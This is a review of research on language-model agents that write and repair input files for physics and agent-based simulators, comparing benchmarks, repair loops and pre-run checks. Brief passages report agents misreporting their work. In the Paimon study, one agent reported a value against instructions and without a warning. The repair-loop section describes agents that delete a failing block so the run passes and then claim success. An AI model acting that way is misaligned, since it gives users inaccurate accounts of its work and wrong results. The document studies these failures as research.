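A parser's grammar defines the form of each statement, but a reference connects statements that may be hundreds of lines apart. A wrong reference can make an almost entirely correct file unusable.

NetLogo is a language for agent-based models, which simulate many individuals, such as animals or voters, that follow simple rules. In *Enhancing GPT-3.5's Proficiency in NetLogo*, Martínez, Llinas and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rewrite 16 procedures from eight published models, then tested whether each one ran in its original model. Without examples in the prompt, 57% of the lines were correct and 4 procedures ran. With three examples, 83% of the lines were correct and 10 procedures ran. Wrong names for variables, procedures and built-in commands caused the failures.

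The team also requested interface elements such as sliders, which NetLogo stores as a list of values. With three examples, 96% of the lines were correct, but only 5 of the 7 elements worked. A slider takes 14 lines, so if each line had an independent 96% chance of being correct, the whole slider would work only about 56% of the time. GPT-3.5 is very old by now, but the same arithmetic applies to better models. At 99.9% per line, a 200-line file would contain an error about 18% of the time. These estimates are rough because a model that gets a name wrong once will often repeat it, so errors cluster in some files.

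Several files make consistency harder still. Chand and Kuntz (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Multi-File DSL Code Generation*, report a study at BMW of an in-house language that describes financial products. It isn't a simulation language, but it has the same combination of strict rules and almost no public code. A generator turns the files into Java and TypeScript, and it rejects a fragment like this one, in the style of the BMW language:

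```
entity ProductTypeB extends FinanceProductBase {
  attribute10: PaymentInterval     // no file defines this type
}
```

The models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, were small, at about 7 billion parameters each. Each received a whole project, typically about six files, and an instruction, such as to add an attribute, and had to return the complete updated project. With a summary of the rules and one worked example, Qwen2.5-Coder scored 0.96 out of 1 for producing the right files and folders, but only 0.59 for making the requested changes inside them, and 17% of its projects matched the reference exactly. DeepSeek-Coder scored 0.87 and 0.57 on the same measures, and 45% of its projects matched exactly.

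Exact match is a strict test, because two different edits can have the same effect. Chand and Kuntz therefore also ran the generator on 20 projects from a fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder, and it accepted 18. One rejected project used an attribute type that didn't exist, and the other put an attribute in a layer where the rules forbid it. Changing one line would have fixed either project. Both errors occurred when the model had to add something, which requires choosing its type and place. The generator accepted every project in which the model only had to delete something or create a new market configuration, often from an existing one.

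### Specification errors

MOOSE would run the rod simulation with any of these mistakes:

```
thermal_conductivity = 1.16     # wrong unit: BTU/(h ft F), not W/(m K)
block = right_half              # wrong region: the copper half is on the left
# (no [right_end] condition)    # omitted: heat can no longer leave there
value = 300                     # a guess: the request said "room temperature"
```

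A conductivity of 2 W/(m K) is about 1.16 in British units. Entering 1.16 in a file that otherwise uses metric units raises the rod's peak temperature by 72%, because the peak is q/(8k), where k is the conductivity.

Suppose the left half of the rod should be copper and the right half steel, but the code assigns each material to the wrong region. The temperature curve is then the mirror image of the correct one. Its peak has the same value but is in the wrong half of the rod, so an engineer who checks only the maximum temperature will not notice the error.

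Leaving out the condition at the right end has a larger effect. A finite-element program such as MOOSE treats an end without a condition as insulated, so u(1) = 0 becomes u′(1) = 0. The solution is then u = 2x(2 − x), which peaks at 2 instead of 0.5. A missing block therefore stops the run only if the simulator requires it; otherwise, the simulator solves a different problem.

Engineers use 293.15 K, 298.15 K and 300 K for "room temperature", and a language model will usually write one of these common values without saying that it made a choice. Patterns in the training text can also override details that the request does contain. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) warns that a generated model's structure may follow patterns from the training data and miss the logic of the system under study. Developers train language models further on coding tasks with automatic tests,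 but a test that only checks whether the program runs will penalise a crash and not an incorrect conductivity value.

If syntax errors come mainly from sparse training text, models should make few of them in a familiar language but still make the other kinds of error. Fachada, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) provide a good test in *Can Large Language Models Implement Agent-Based Models?* They gave language models a complete written specification of a predator-prey simulation and asked for a Python version, with no repairs. The table covers six attempts by each of 16 models.

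| Outcome | Attempts (of 96) |
|---|---|
| No usable code | 3 |
| Syntax error | 3 |
| Crash or timeout | 25 |
| Output in the wrong format | 30 |
| Ran, but results differed statistically from the reference | 15 |
| Results matched the reference | 20 |

Only three attempts had syntax errors, whereas most failures in Gleam and MoonBit, the two new languages that Giagnorio and colleagues tested, were syntax errors. An automatic check can find some departures from the request. Here it caught 30 programs with the wrong output format, which it could do because the prompt listed the required columns. But 15 of the 35 programs that passed the check simulated the wrong population dynamics.

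Fachada and colleagues found these errors by running each program 30 times under each of two sets of parameters and comparing the results with a validated NetLogo version. Three of the 15 programs matched the reference under one set but failed under the other, which produces denser populations. Testing with the first set alone would have missed their errors. Results also varied widely between models, all of which date from mid-2025 or earlier. GPT-4.1 succeeded in all six attempts and its predecessor, GPT-4o, in none.

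### The Exudyn study of mechanical models

The most detailed error counts come from mechanics. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026) tested models on Exudyn, which simulates machines made of connected bodies and takes Python code as input. They wrote 84 task templates, from a single swinging mass to a wind turbine with flexible parts, and filled them with random values for masses, lengths and other parameters.

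The harness supplies documentation in two steps because the models were assumed to know little about Exudyn. The language model first reads the task and a list of components, such as rigid bodies, joints and springs, and selects the ones it needs. The harness then adds the descriptions of those components to the context, along with anything they depend on. For the medium tasks, the full set of 25 descriptions takes about 5,000 tokens, but even the most complicated task needs only six of them. Selecting too many components does not lower the score, but omitting an essential one usually makes the task fail.

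The language model then writes the whole program in one attempt. The harness runs this program and an expert's reference model with the same numbers and solver settings. It also converts both into graphs, in which bodies, joints and loads are points and the connections between them are lines. If the connections differ, the language model has built a different machine, but if only the labels differ, it has built the right machine with a wrong mass, stiffness or position.

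The table gives the results, in per cent, for 1,000 rigid-body tasks. "Passed everything" also requires the right components and the right graph labels.

| Model | Right components | Ran to the end | Right connections | Same motion as the reference | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 96.1 | 91.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.6 | 98.9 | 98.2 | 91.5 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 95.8 | 94.0 | 91.0 | 83.3 | 82.1 |
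| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 97.0 | 95.9 | 94.3 | 84.3 | 81.1 |
| Average of the eight best open-weight models | 95.9 | 90.1 | 88.6 | 77.5 | 73.0 |

Simulation models that ran usually had the right connections, and most of their failures came from wrong numerical values. For the eight best open-weight language models, 9.9% of tasks didn't run to the end, and 17.1% ran but failed another check. Gerstmayr and colleagues describe the 17.1% as hard-to-detect physical or kinematic errors, which is a little too strong. The motion differed from the reference in 12.6% of tasks, but the remaining 4.5% reproduced the motion and failed only on the components or the graph. A sound simulation model can fail this way. For example, one spring-damper is physically equivalent to a separate spring and damper but gives a different graph.

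Code from Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model in the study, failed to run in only 0.3% of tasks but produced the wrong motion in another 3.6%. The model made far fewer errors of both kinds than the others, but an execution check would have missed most of its errors.

The graph labels show which numbers were wrong. Across five open-weight models, the average run of 1,000 tasks had about 40 errors each in the positions of attachment points, in masses and inertias, and in joints and springs, but fewer than two in loads. When the models reasoned at length before answering, position errors fell by a factor of three and inertia errors by a factor of four, but errors in joints and springs fell by only 30%. This fits the idea that some specification errors come from writing down the first plausible value. But reasoning also lowered the overall success of two of the five models.

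Flexible parts were much harder because the model had to construct their exact shape. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 65% of the machines with flexible parts, GPT-5.2 completed 60%, and six open-weight models averaged 25%. A machine may need up to three parts, and a mistake in any of them fails the whole task. Two of the hardest parts, a mounting bracket and a bearing block on a pedestal, need a bevel on particular edges. Models often picked the wrong edges, and Claude Opus 4.8 never got the bearing block right.

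Another task was to stand a table on the ground. The part's origin is at the centre of the tabletop, so the correct height for it is

z = (height of the feet) + (thickness of the plate)/2.

Many models used only the height of the feet, which puts the table half a plate's thickness too low. The line of code is valid and the number comes from the request, but the model did not account for the origin it had defined when it made the part.

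Gerstmayr and colleagues checked the tasks that the best commercial language model failed, and found about as many errors in their own task descriptions and reference models as the language model made on the rigid-body tasks. They corrected their own errors, but a less carefully checked benchmark could easily count human errors against the language model.

### Benign, loud and silent errors

*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes Paimon, an agent system that simulates the motion of individual atoms. Because the same kind of mistake in a file can do different amounts of harm, the paper classifies errors by their effect. A benign error leaves the result physically valid, a loud error causes a crash or an obviously absurd result, and a silent error gives a plausible but wrong result.

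Their example is the time step, the interval at which the simulator recalculates the forces on the atoms. Suppose the user requests 2 femtoseconds (1 fs is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). A step of 1 fs is harmless and only makes the simulation slower. At 3 fs the simulation still finishes, but the computed thermodynamics are wrong. At 10 fs, roughly the time in which a bond to a hydrogen atom vibrates once, the simulation crashes. All three are the same specification error in the same line of code, but the 10 fs error is safer than the 3 fs error because the crash alerts the user.

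Paimon's scripts for LAMMPS, a widely used atomistic simulator, contained subtler cases. GPT-5-mini wrote them with passages retrieved from the manual, and LAMMPS's own syntax check had already removed the syntax errors. One task was to measure how far lithium ions drift through a liquid. Of 100 scripts, 99 failed, and all of those misused the `com` option in a line like this:

```
compute drift lithium msd com yes
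```

The model used the `com` option, which subtracts the average motion of the selected atoms, here the lithium, but the task called for subtracting the motion of the whole system. The instructions had asked for the system's centre-of-mass momentum to be removed, and Park and colleagues think the model confused this with `com`. This error is typical of prediction from sparse text, because the wording of the request made a wrong option more probable. When GPT-5, a stronger model, first marked the relevant passages in the manual, 66 of 100 scripts were correct.

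In a second task, on heat conduction, 42 of 100 scripts were correct. The most common mistake was leaving out the keyword `virial`. Without it, LAMMPS defaults to including a contribution that doesn't belong in the calculation. In a third task, which deposits copper atoms on a surface, every script failed with an obvious error. The manual explains how to define a region on one page and restricts the regions allowed for deposition on another, and the model missed the restriction.

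Park and colleagues also ran a complete study of lithium diffusion 30 times with Paimon, using GPT-5 and additional checks. Experts found no errors in 22 runs, benign errors in 4 and silent errors in 4. A single GPT-5 agent with the same tools and instructions succeeded in 17 runs, made silent errors in 12 and had one loud failure, in which a wrong unit conversion gave an impossible result.

Some of these labels depended on what the agent told the user. In four of Paimon's runs, the simulation was slightly too short for a reliable value, but the agent reported the value despite instructions to extend the simulation. The experts classed the error as benign in the three runs where the agent added that the fit was inadequate and recommended a longer simulation, and as silent in the fourth, where it left out the warning.

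## Simulator error messages as feedback

A loud error is inconvenient, but it gives the agent something to work with. The harness can put the simulator's error message into the context, and the language model can use it to correct the input file. Repeating this gives a repair loop:

```
file    = generate(request, documentation, examples)
history = empty

repeat until the repair budget is spent:
    problems = parse and validate(file)          # usually seconds
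    if there are no problems:
        log = run simulator(file)                # seconds to days
        if log passes the acceptance test:
            return file
        problems = relevant part of log
    cause = diagnose(request, file, problems, history)
    add file and problems to history
    file  = edit(file, cause)

return "not solved"
```

*Foam-Agent 2.0* (Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical feedback loop for OpenFOAM. When a run fails, a program searches the log for known error patterns and records each error's message, location and severity. A language model acting as reviewer reads these records together with the affected files, similar tutorial cases and earlier attempts, then proposes the smallest set of changes that should remove the errors. The loop ends when the simulation runs or after a maximum number of rounds (10 in the tests).

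Agents have to select the relevant part of the log because solvers print their progress at every time step, so one line about a missing setting can follow thousands of lines of numbers. A fixed list of patterns can also miss errors. According to Li and colleagues, Foam-Agent's list doesn't cover some floating-point failures, which occur when a calculation produces an invalid number.

### One message through the loop

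Shi and Zhang's prompt for their OpenFOAM tests includes an example error message, `div(phi,(p|rho)) is undefined`. OpenFOAM divides the fluid into cells and has to estimate values on the faces between them. The file `system/fvSchemes` specifies how to do this for each term in the equations. The term in the message describes how the flow (`phi`) carries the pressure divided by the density (`p|rho`).

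Suppose an agent has adapted an older case to a compressible gas, and the older case has no entry for this term. A parser accepts the file because every line in it has the right form. The program that builds the mesh also finishes, since it doesn't need the entry. Then the solver starts, looks for the entry and stops. The harness extracts the message from the log, and the language model adds one line:

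```
divSchemes
{
    default             none;            // no fallback for missing terms
    div(phi,U)          Gauss upwind;
    div(phi,(p|rho))    Gauss linear;    // added after the error
}
```

The solver runs again. If another entry is missing, it stops there, and the agent needs another round.

In many programming languages a vertical bar means "or", so a model may read the message this way and add one entry for p and another for rho, which leaves the error in place. Shi and Zhang therefore instruct the agent to copy an undefined keyword exactly. They also tell it to change as few files as possible and to leave alone any value the user specified.

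The message supplies only the left half of the new line, so the agent has to take the other half from a tutorial or general knowledge. A successful run doesn't show whether it chose well, because `Gauss upwind` would remove the error just as well as `Gauss linear`, even though it blurs sharp changes in the flow more.

### Clear and misleading messages

*From LLMs to Agents in Programming* tested 16 models, with 135 million to 70 billion parameters, on 699 C programming tasks. Each model wrote the programs once without a compiler and once with the compiler's messages and up to five attempts. With the compiler, the share of programs that compiled rose for every model, by 5 to 79 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 92.0% to 99.9%.

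Undefined references fell by 87% and syntax errors by 75%, but code in the wrong language fell by only 44%. The error message for an undefined reference contains the name to correct. A C compiler given Python prints a series of syntax errors, none of which indicates that the whole program is in the wrong language. The percentages are somewhat inflated because they come only from tasks where the compiler had made a large difference.

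The compiler helped less with making the programs work correctly. The researchers inspected every model's programs for three of the tasks. With the compiler, incorrect programs fell from 26 to 14 out of 48, but correct ones rose only from 12 to 16. The others were partly correct, meaning they compiled and attempted the task but lacked something essential.

The most useful simulator error messages include the parameter's name, its line in the file and the permitted values. For example, if an OpenFOAM case contains an unknown boundary type, the message lists the valid types, and picking one from a list is much easier for an agent than recalling it.

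Other messages describe a late symptom of a mistake. *SPARC* (2026), which describes an agent for electrical circuits, gives the example of a simulator that stops with "timestep too small" when the cause may be inconsistent parameters. An agent that follows the message literally will adjust the time step. Convergence errors can mislead in the same way. If a file for the heated rod leaves out the conditions at both ends, the rod generates heat that can't escape, so no steady temperature exists. The solver would typically report that it failed to converge, without mentioning the ends. Allowing more iterations would not help, and loosening the tolerance might make the solver accept a meaningless answer.

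A silent error produces no message. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) writes the feedback from a solver as

feedback = the error trace, if the solver reports a failure; otherwise nothing.

The feedback loop therefore stops working once the file runs, because the simulator no longer returns an error message. This is how the agent at the German Aerospace Centre could reach a pass rate of 0.923 in Modelica with a fidelity of zero. A report on the physics in the file can replace the missing message, but in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026) such a report helped some models and hurt others.

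### Checks before the run

A simulator may reach an error only after building a large mesh or computing for hours, so it makes sense to find as many errors as possible beforehand. Abulawi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Frontier Agentic Technology in MOOSEnger, a Multiphysics-Capable AI Assistant*, list the checks that MOOSEnger, Li and colleagues' agent for MOOSE, makes in order of cost:

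1. A parser looks for unbalanced brackets and duplicate blocks.
2. The harness compares the names of blocks, object types and parameters with those in the installed version of MOOSE.
3. A language server, the kind of program that underlines mistakes in a code editor, gives the line and column of each remaining problem.
4. MOOSE checks the input without carrying out the simulation.
5. If the task requires it, MOOSE builds only the mesh, makes a short test run or runs the full simulation.

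In the faulty versions of the rod file, the invented object `UniformHeatSource` would fail at the second step. Detecting the wrong boundary name, `left_end`, requires a check that has access to the mesh. A file with no boundary condition at the right end would pass all five steps.

Li and colleagues demonstrated the sequence on a published benchmark, a hexagonal duct from a sodium-cooled reactor that bends when one side is hotter than the other. They used the open-weight language model Gemma 4 31B. The checks found parameters that the `Executioner` block doesn't accept and an invalid solid mechanics block. After three rounds of checking and repair, no errors remained. The whole task took 86 seconds, and the result showed the same bowed shape as the published model. However, the agent had been allowed to read a published reference input, so the example is stronger evidence of repair than of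 independent modelling.

SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, had a similar experience with JutulGPT, its agent for the reservoir simulator JutulDarcy. *Talking to your simulator* (Lie, Torben and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version, which wrote the whole script in one attempt, either copied an existing example unchanged or invented code that didn't work. The developers then added a linter, which checks code for errors without running it, and let the agent correct what it found. The results improved dramatically. In one task, the agent called a function with named arguments where JutulDarcy expects them in a fixed order. It fixed this in one round and delivered two working simulations in under a minute. Lie and colleagues advise simulator developers to treat error messages as infrastructure for agents as well as text for people.

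### MOOSEnger on 200 requests

Li and colleagues tested the complete system on eight kinds of problem, with 25 requests for each. A request counted as solved if MOOSE ran the final file and returned exit code 0, which usually means a program finished without an error. For comparison, the same language models wrote files in a single attempt, without documentation or tools. The table shows how many files ran.

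| Problem (25 requests each) | GPT 5.2 alone | GPT 5.2 in MOOSEnger | Gemma 4 31B in MOOSEnger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 9 | 25 | 23 |
| Heat conduction over time | 0 | 23 | 21 |
| Elastic deformation of solids | 0 | 24 | 22 |
| Plasticity (permanent deformation) | 0 | 21 | 15 |
| Flow through porous material | 1 | 23 | 17 |
| Fluid flow (Navier–Stokes equations) | 0 | 21 | 16 |
| Phase field (moving boundaries inside a material) | 0 | 21 | 17 |
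| Reactor meshes | 0 | 21 | 22 |
| All 200 | 10 (5%) | 179 (89.5%) | 153 (76.5%) |

Without the harness, Gemma 4 31B produced no file that ran. With it, the model came within two requests of GPT 5.2 on the first three kinds of problem but was clearly behind on plasticity and the flow problems. The harness therefore closed much of the gap between the two models, mainly on the easier physics.

These gains are very large, but they come from the whole harness, which retrieved documentation and examples, checked the files, ran the simulator and let the model try again. Li and colleagues have not yet tested these parts separately. They also plan to report how closely the retrieved examples resembled the requests.

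Exit code 0 is a weak test for many of the requests. One is for a minimal diffusion input that the agent expects "to work with common MOOSE apps", and almost any diffusion example from the repository would satisfy it. Another describes an epoxy plate with a copper disc that gives off 10 watts, which the agent has to convert into heat per unit volume. MOOSE would return exit code 0 whether or not the conversion was right. Abulawi and colleagues give the same totals but describe a success as a file that also matches the requested physics, geometry and outputs. Li and colleagues' more detailed protocol requires only the exit code, so it is safer to assume that the totals count files that met that requirement alone.

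### The method of manufactured solutions

To test the numerical results as well, Li and colleagues needed problems with known answers. Few realistic equations have an exact solution that can be written down. In the method of manufactured solutions, researchers instead choose the answer first and then work out which problem it solves.

One of their cases is steady diffusion on a square with sides of length 1:

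−(∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y²) = f, with u = 0 on all four edges.

They chose the solution u* = sin(πx) sin(πy), which is zero on every edge. Differentiating it twice with respect to x gives −π²u*, and the same holds for y. Substituting both into the equation shows that the source has to be

f = 2π² sin(πx) sin(πy).

If the simulator receives this source and these edge conditions, its result u_h should be close to u*. The error is

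E = √( ∫ (u_h − u*)² dx dy ),

taken over the whole square, and a file passed if E was at most 0.1 for every unknown in the problem.

The ten cases ranged from diffusion to fluid flow and the deformation of a heated solid. The prompt stated each problem completely, including the formula for the source, and Gemma 4 31B had to choose the mesh and the right MOOSE objects. A separate language model judged that all ten files expressed the requested problem. Eight of the files ran and met the error limit.

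The limit of 0.1 is loose, since it is a fifth of the size of u*, which is 0.5 by the same measure. A file with a diffusion coefficient of 1.2 instead of 1 would give an error of about 0.083 and pass. The errors in the eight successful cases were much smaller, between 0.00011 and 0.023, and the error in the diffusion case above was 0.00016. Those files almost certainly contained the right equations. Engineers normally also repeat such a test on finer meshes to see whether the error shrinks at the expected rate, which Li and colleagues leave for future work.

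The two failures show how much messages can differ in usefulness. In the fluid-flow case, the file contained lines like these:

```
type  = DirichletBC
value = u_sol          # the name of a function, where a number must go
```

MOOSE reported invalid syntax for a parameter that takes a number. The fix is to use an object that accepts a function, such as `FunctionDirichletBC`. Surprisingly, the repair loop didn't find this fix, even though the message points almost directly to the mistake.

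The other failure was a diffusion problem with insulated edges. Adding a constant to any solution gives another solution, so the request also fixed the average of u at 2. The agent included this constraint but configured it wrongly. MOOSE stopped after 50 iterations with the code `DIVERGED_MAX_IT`, which does not identify the constraint as the cause. Li and colleagues found the cause by inspecting the file themselves.

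### How many failures a loop recovers

Foam-Agent provides a cleaner measure of what repair adds, because Yue and colleagues ran it with and without the reviewer. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 45% to 57% of 110 OpenFOAM cases ran without the reviewer, and 86% to 88% ran with it. The reviewer needed fewer than two rounds per case on average and added 6% to 26% to the amount of text processed. In a second experiment, the agent wrote the files in order of dependency, with each earlier file in the context. This raised success from 48% to 56% without the reviewer, but only from 86% to 88% with it. Careful generation therefore helps much less when the agent can correct the errors afterwards.

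*GENIUS* (Soleymanibrojeni, Aydin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed figures on successive attempts. Its agent writes input for Quantum ESPRESSO, a simulator that computes the properties of materials from the behaviour of their electrons. Chemists and physicists who normally use other simulators wrote the 295 requests. When Quantum ESPRESSO stops on an error, it writes a description of the error to a file called `CRASH`. One language model extracts keywords from this file, the harness looks up the matching documentation, and another model corrects the input. After three failed repairs, a different model starts again from the original template, without the record of the earlier attempts. Three models take turns in this way, the strongest last.

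Quantum ESPRESSO accepted 42 of the 295 files (14.2%) on the first attempt, even though the harness had already supplied documentation and suggested parameters. The feedback loop then recovered 193 of the 253 failures (76.3%), bringing the total to 235 files, or about 80%. Acceptance required only that the program read the file and run for up to 60 seconds without crashing. Soleymanibrojeni and colleagues argue that malformed input usually fails within that time, but they make no claim about the scientific results. The models all date from 2024.

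Soleymanibrojeni and colleagues fitted a curve to the successes at each attempt,

S(x) = 11.1 e^(−0.46x) + 7.0 per cent,

where x is the number of repairs so far. The curve falls from about 18% to 7%, and they conclude that attempts after roughly the sixth bring little benefit. That seems too pessimistic. S(x) is a share of the 235 files that eventually succeeded, so it falls partly because fewer failing files are left to repair. According to the curve, the first repair fixed about 33 of 253 failing files, or 13%. The ninth fixed about 17 of the remaining 78, or 22%. Returns per attempt declined, but a file that was still failing did not become harder to fix, perhaps because the strongest model had taken over by then. A larger budget might have recovered more files.

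For the C programs, by contrast, all but the two smallest models had produced at least 92% of their eventual successes by the third attempt. The number of attempts worth paying for evidently depends on the language, the model and the cost of a run.

### General coding agents against specialised systems

Foam-Agent, GENIUS and MOOSEnger each use a loop built for one simulator. Shi and Zhang tested whether such specialised loops are still necessary, using four general coding agents: Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.5, CodeWhale with DeepSeek V4, and OpenCode with Qwen3.5-Plus. The table gives the number of cases each agent solved, next to the published result of the specialised system.

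| Benchmark | Simulator | Cases | Specialised system | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 | Qwen3.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoamBench | OpenFOAM | 110 | 97 | 106 | 102 | 98 | 85 |
| MetaOpenFOAM, version 1 | OpenFOAM | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| MetaOpenFOAM, version 2 | OpenFOAM | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| NL2FOAM | OpenFOAM | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 18 |
| MCP-SIM | FEniCS | 12 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
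| FEABench | COMSOL | 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Only FoamBench is large enough to distinguish between the systems. Nearly every agent solved nearly every case on three of the other benchmarks, which required only that the simulation run to convergence. For example, all four general agents did better than MCP-SIM, but by only one case. MCP-SIM uses six agents based on GPT-4o to clarify the request, write and run the code, diagnose errors and rewrite the input. FEABench, which uses the commercial simulator COMSOL, requires a number within 10% of the reference, and no agent solved more than a third of it. Shi and Zhang ran each configuration once.

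The FoamBench totals of 106 cases (96.4%) and 97 (88.2%) use different criteria. Foam-Agent's 97 cases only had to run, whereas the general agents' cases also had to reproduce the reference solution's velocity and pressure fields. *CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2025), which introduced FoamBench, reports that Foam-Agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 34% when the results had to be physically accurate. That paper's version of the benchmark includes 16 harder cases, but they can't account for most of the gap between 34% and 88.2%. The general agents' lead is therefore larger than the totals suggest, though how much of it comes from newer language models is unknown.

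The 96.4% figure also depends on the tutorials. Shi and Zhang ran Claude Opus 4.6 without tutorials, with a list of tutorials it could open, and with instructions to read the relevant tutorial before writing anything.

| Benchmark | No tutorials | Optional | Compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoamBench (110) | 89 (80.9%) | 102 (92.7%) | 106 (96.4%) |
| SimBench, for PyChrono (45) | 22 (48.9%) | 22 (48.9%) | 25 (55.6%) |
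| MCP-SIM (12) | 12 (100%) | 12 (100%) | 12 (100%) |

The main result comes from using compulsory tutorials. The tutorials helped much less on SimBench, where Shi and Zhang think the difficulty is modelling rather than remembering the syntax.

In another test, the agent was told to review its own files before running the solver, as reviewers do in many specialised systems. It solved 106 cases with the instruction and 106 without it. This result doesn't count against parsers, schemas or mesh checks, because they give the model new information, while rereading a file does not.

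Finally, they limited how many times the agent could run an OpenFOAM program.

| Maximum number of program runs | Cases solved (of 110) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (0.9%) |
| 2 | 79 (71.8%) |
| 3 | 85 (77.3%) |
| 5 | 99 (90.0%) |
| 10 | 106 (96.4%) |

A typical case needs one program to build the mesh and another to solve the equations, so an agent limited to one run can't finish it, however good its files are. The 0.9% at one run therefore doesn't measure first-attempt success, and the baseline for judging repair is the 71.8% at two runs.

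Shi and Zhang attribute the rise from 71.8% to 96.4% to repair, but some of it must have another cause. They note that some cases need additional programs, such as `setFields`, which sets the initial state in part of the geometry. FoamBench has ten shallow-water cases and ten breaking-dam cases, and both kinds normally need `setFields` to place the water. Up to 20 of the 27 cases gained after the second run may therefore have needed the extra runs even with perfect files.

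### How closely the cases resemble the tutorials

Somasekharan and colleagues made the 110 cases by varying the boundary conditions and parameters of 11 OpenFOAM tutorials, so every case closely resembles one of the tutorials that the agent must read. Shi and Zhang's prompt requires the agent to find the most similar tutorial, read and copy every file in it, and change only what the request mentions. The agent may not refine the mesh on its own judgement, because the result would no longer line up with the reference solution.

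Some of the prompt's instructions fit particular cases. One is a warning that a request for "uniform" initial conditions doesn't apply to a region with a water depth of 0.009 m above a bump, and one of the 11 tutorials is a shallow-water flow over a square bump. Shi and Zhang acknowledge that their prompt contains engineering judgement, but a hint this specific makes the agent look more general than it is.

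The 96.4% is thus good evidence that an agent can adapt a suitable tutorial, which is a large part of ordinary engineering work, but weak evidence about how it handles new problems. Shi and Zhang left out the original benchmark's 16 harder cases, which have no matching tutorial and require the agent to create a geometry and choose a turbulence model. Performance on those cases was generally poor in 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none. Shi and Zhang also list failures in which the agent copies every setting from the tutorial and misses a condition implied by the request.

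### Whether simulator-specific machinery is worth building

Shi and Zhang conclude that adding specialised components to a general agent helps little, while Li and colleagues credit their simulator-aware harness, MOOSEnger, with raising success from 5% to 89.5%. These results are compatible because the baselines were different. Li and colleagues' baseline was a language model with no documentation, no simulator and one attempt, whereas Shi and Zhang's general agents already had tutorials, the solver and up to ten runs. Most of MOOSEnger's gain could come from having documentation, a simulator and repeated attempts.

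Neither group has tested the same language model on the 200 MOOSE requests both in MOOSEnger and in a general coding agent with MOOSE's repository and executable, which would settle the question. Until then, documentation and access to the simulator look like the first things to provide, and a strong model may need little else. Specialised checks are easier to justify when the model is weaker, as with an open-weight model that has to run on a company's own computers, or when each run takes a lot of computing time. A general agent can discover a wrong boundary name by running the solver, but if the simulation has to wait in a queue for a day, it is worth checking the mesh first, which takes a second.

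### How repair loops fail

Some repair loops stop making progress. In the C study, Gemma 3 27B changed an average of 0.1 lines per program between its third and fourth attempts and none between its fourth and fifth, so it was resubmitting the same faulty programs. Some harnesses try to detect this. Shi and Zhang's agents must change strategy when the same error occurs three times, and MOOSEnger checks for repeated messages and for revisions that alternate between two versions. GENIUS starts afresh after three failures.

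Starting over can also destroy parts that worked. In *Reliability by Architecture*, Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026) describe an example from GEOS, a simulator of underground flow and rock deformation. While developing their agent, they had a language model regenerate a whole input file to remove some warnings about events, which determine when the solver runs. The warnings went away, but the new file lacked the event that drove the solver, and GEOS exited without taking a time step. They then limited which edits a repair may make. MOOSEnger keeps the last accepted file and tests every revision separately, so a failed repair can't overwrite a working version, though this doesn't help if the damaged file passes the tests.

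A loop fails most seriously when it removes the error but leaves the simulation wrong, because the agent then reports success. In the rod file with the wrong boundary name `left_end`, correcting the name to `left` solves the problem. Deleting the whole boundary-condition block also removes the error, but the simulation then treats that end as insulated and gives a peak temperature of 2 instead of 0.5. An acceptance test based on the exit code would accept either repair. MOOSEnger can store corrections that pass validation and retrieve them in later sessions, so the mistake may spread if validation only requires the file to run.

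## Leaving less for the model to write

A repair loop starts only after the model has made an error, and the correction may introduce new ones. A harness can prevent some errors by giving the model less to write. It can block invalid text as the model produces it, give the model a short form or a set of commands to use instead of writing an input file, or calculate values that the model would otherwise guess. None of these methods requires fine-tuning, but someone has to supply the grammar, the form or the rules.

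### Blocking invalid tokens

In constrained decoding, a program removes every next token that would make the text invalid, and the model chooses among the rest. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) gives an exact definition. If x is the text so far, V the model's vocabulary and L the set of all valid files, the permitted tokens are

c(x) = { v in V : for some text y, the file xvy belongs to L }.

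A token is permitted as long as some valid file begins with the text so far and that token. The language's grammar defines L.

Suppose a model is writing the source term of the heated rod and has reached `type =`. The grammar allows three objects here: `HeatConduction`, `HeatSource` and `BodyForce`. With made-up probabilities, the step looks like this:

| Next token | Model's probability | Permitted? | Probability after blocking |
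|---|---|---|---|
| `Uniform` | 0.5 | No | 0 |
| `Heat` | 0.3 | Yes | 0.6 |
| `Body` | 0.2 | Yes | 0.4 |

Without the grammar, the model would probably have started writing the invented name `UniformHeatSource`. The program discards the first token of that name and rescales the probabilities of the other two tokens so that they add up to 1. If the model picks `Heat`, the grammar then permits both `Conduction` and `Source`, although only `Source` is right in this block. The grammar guarantees the form of the file but contains no information about the request, so it also permits any number after `value =`, whether 8 or 80.

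An ordinary grammar also accepts any well-formed name, including the wrong boundary name `left_end`. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) describes a method in which the program updates the grammar as the model writes, so that the model can refer only to names that exist at that point, including those it has just declared. In tests on SQL and two more specialised languages, this eliminated references to undefined names. For MOOSE, the program would also need the names that the mesh generator creates.

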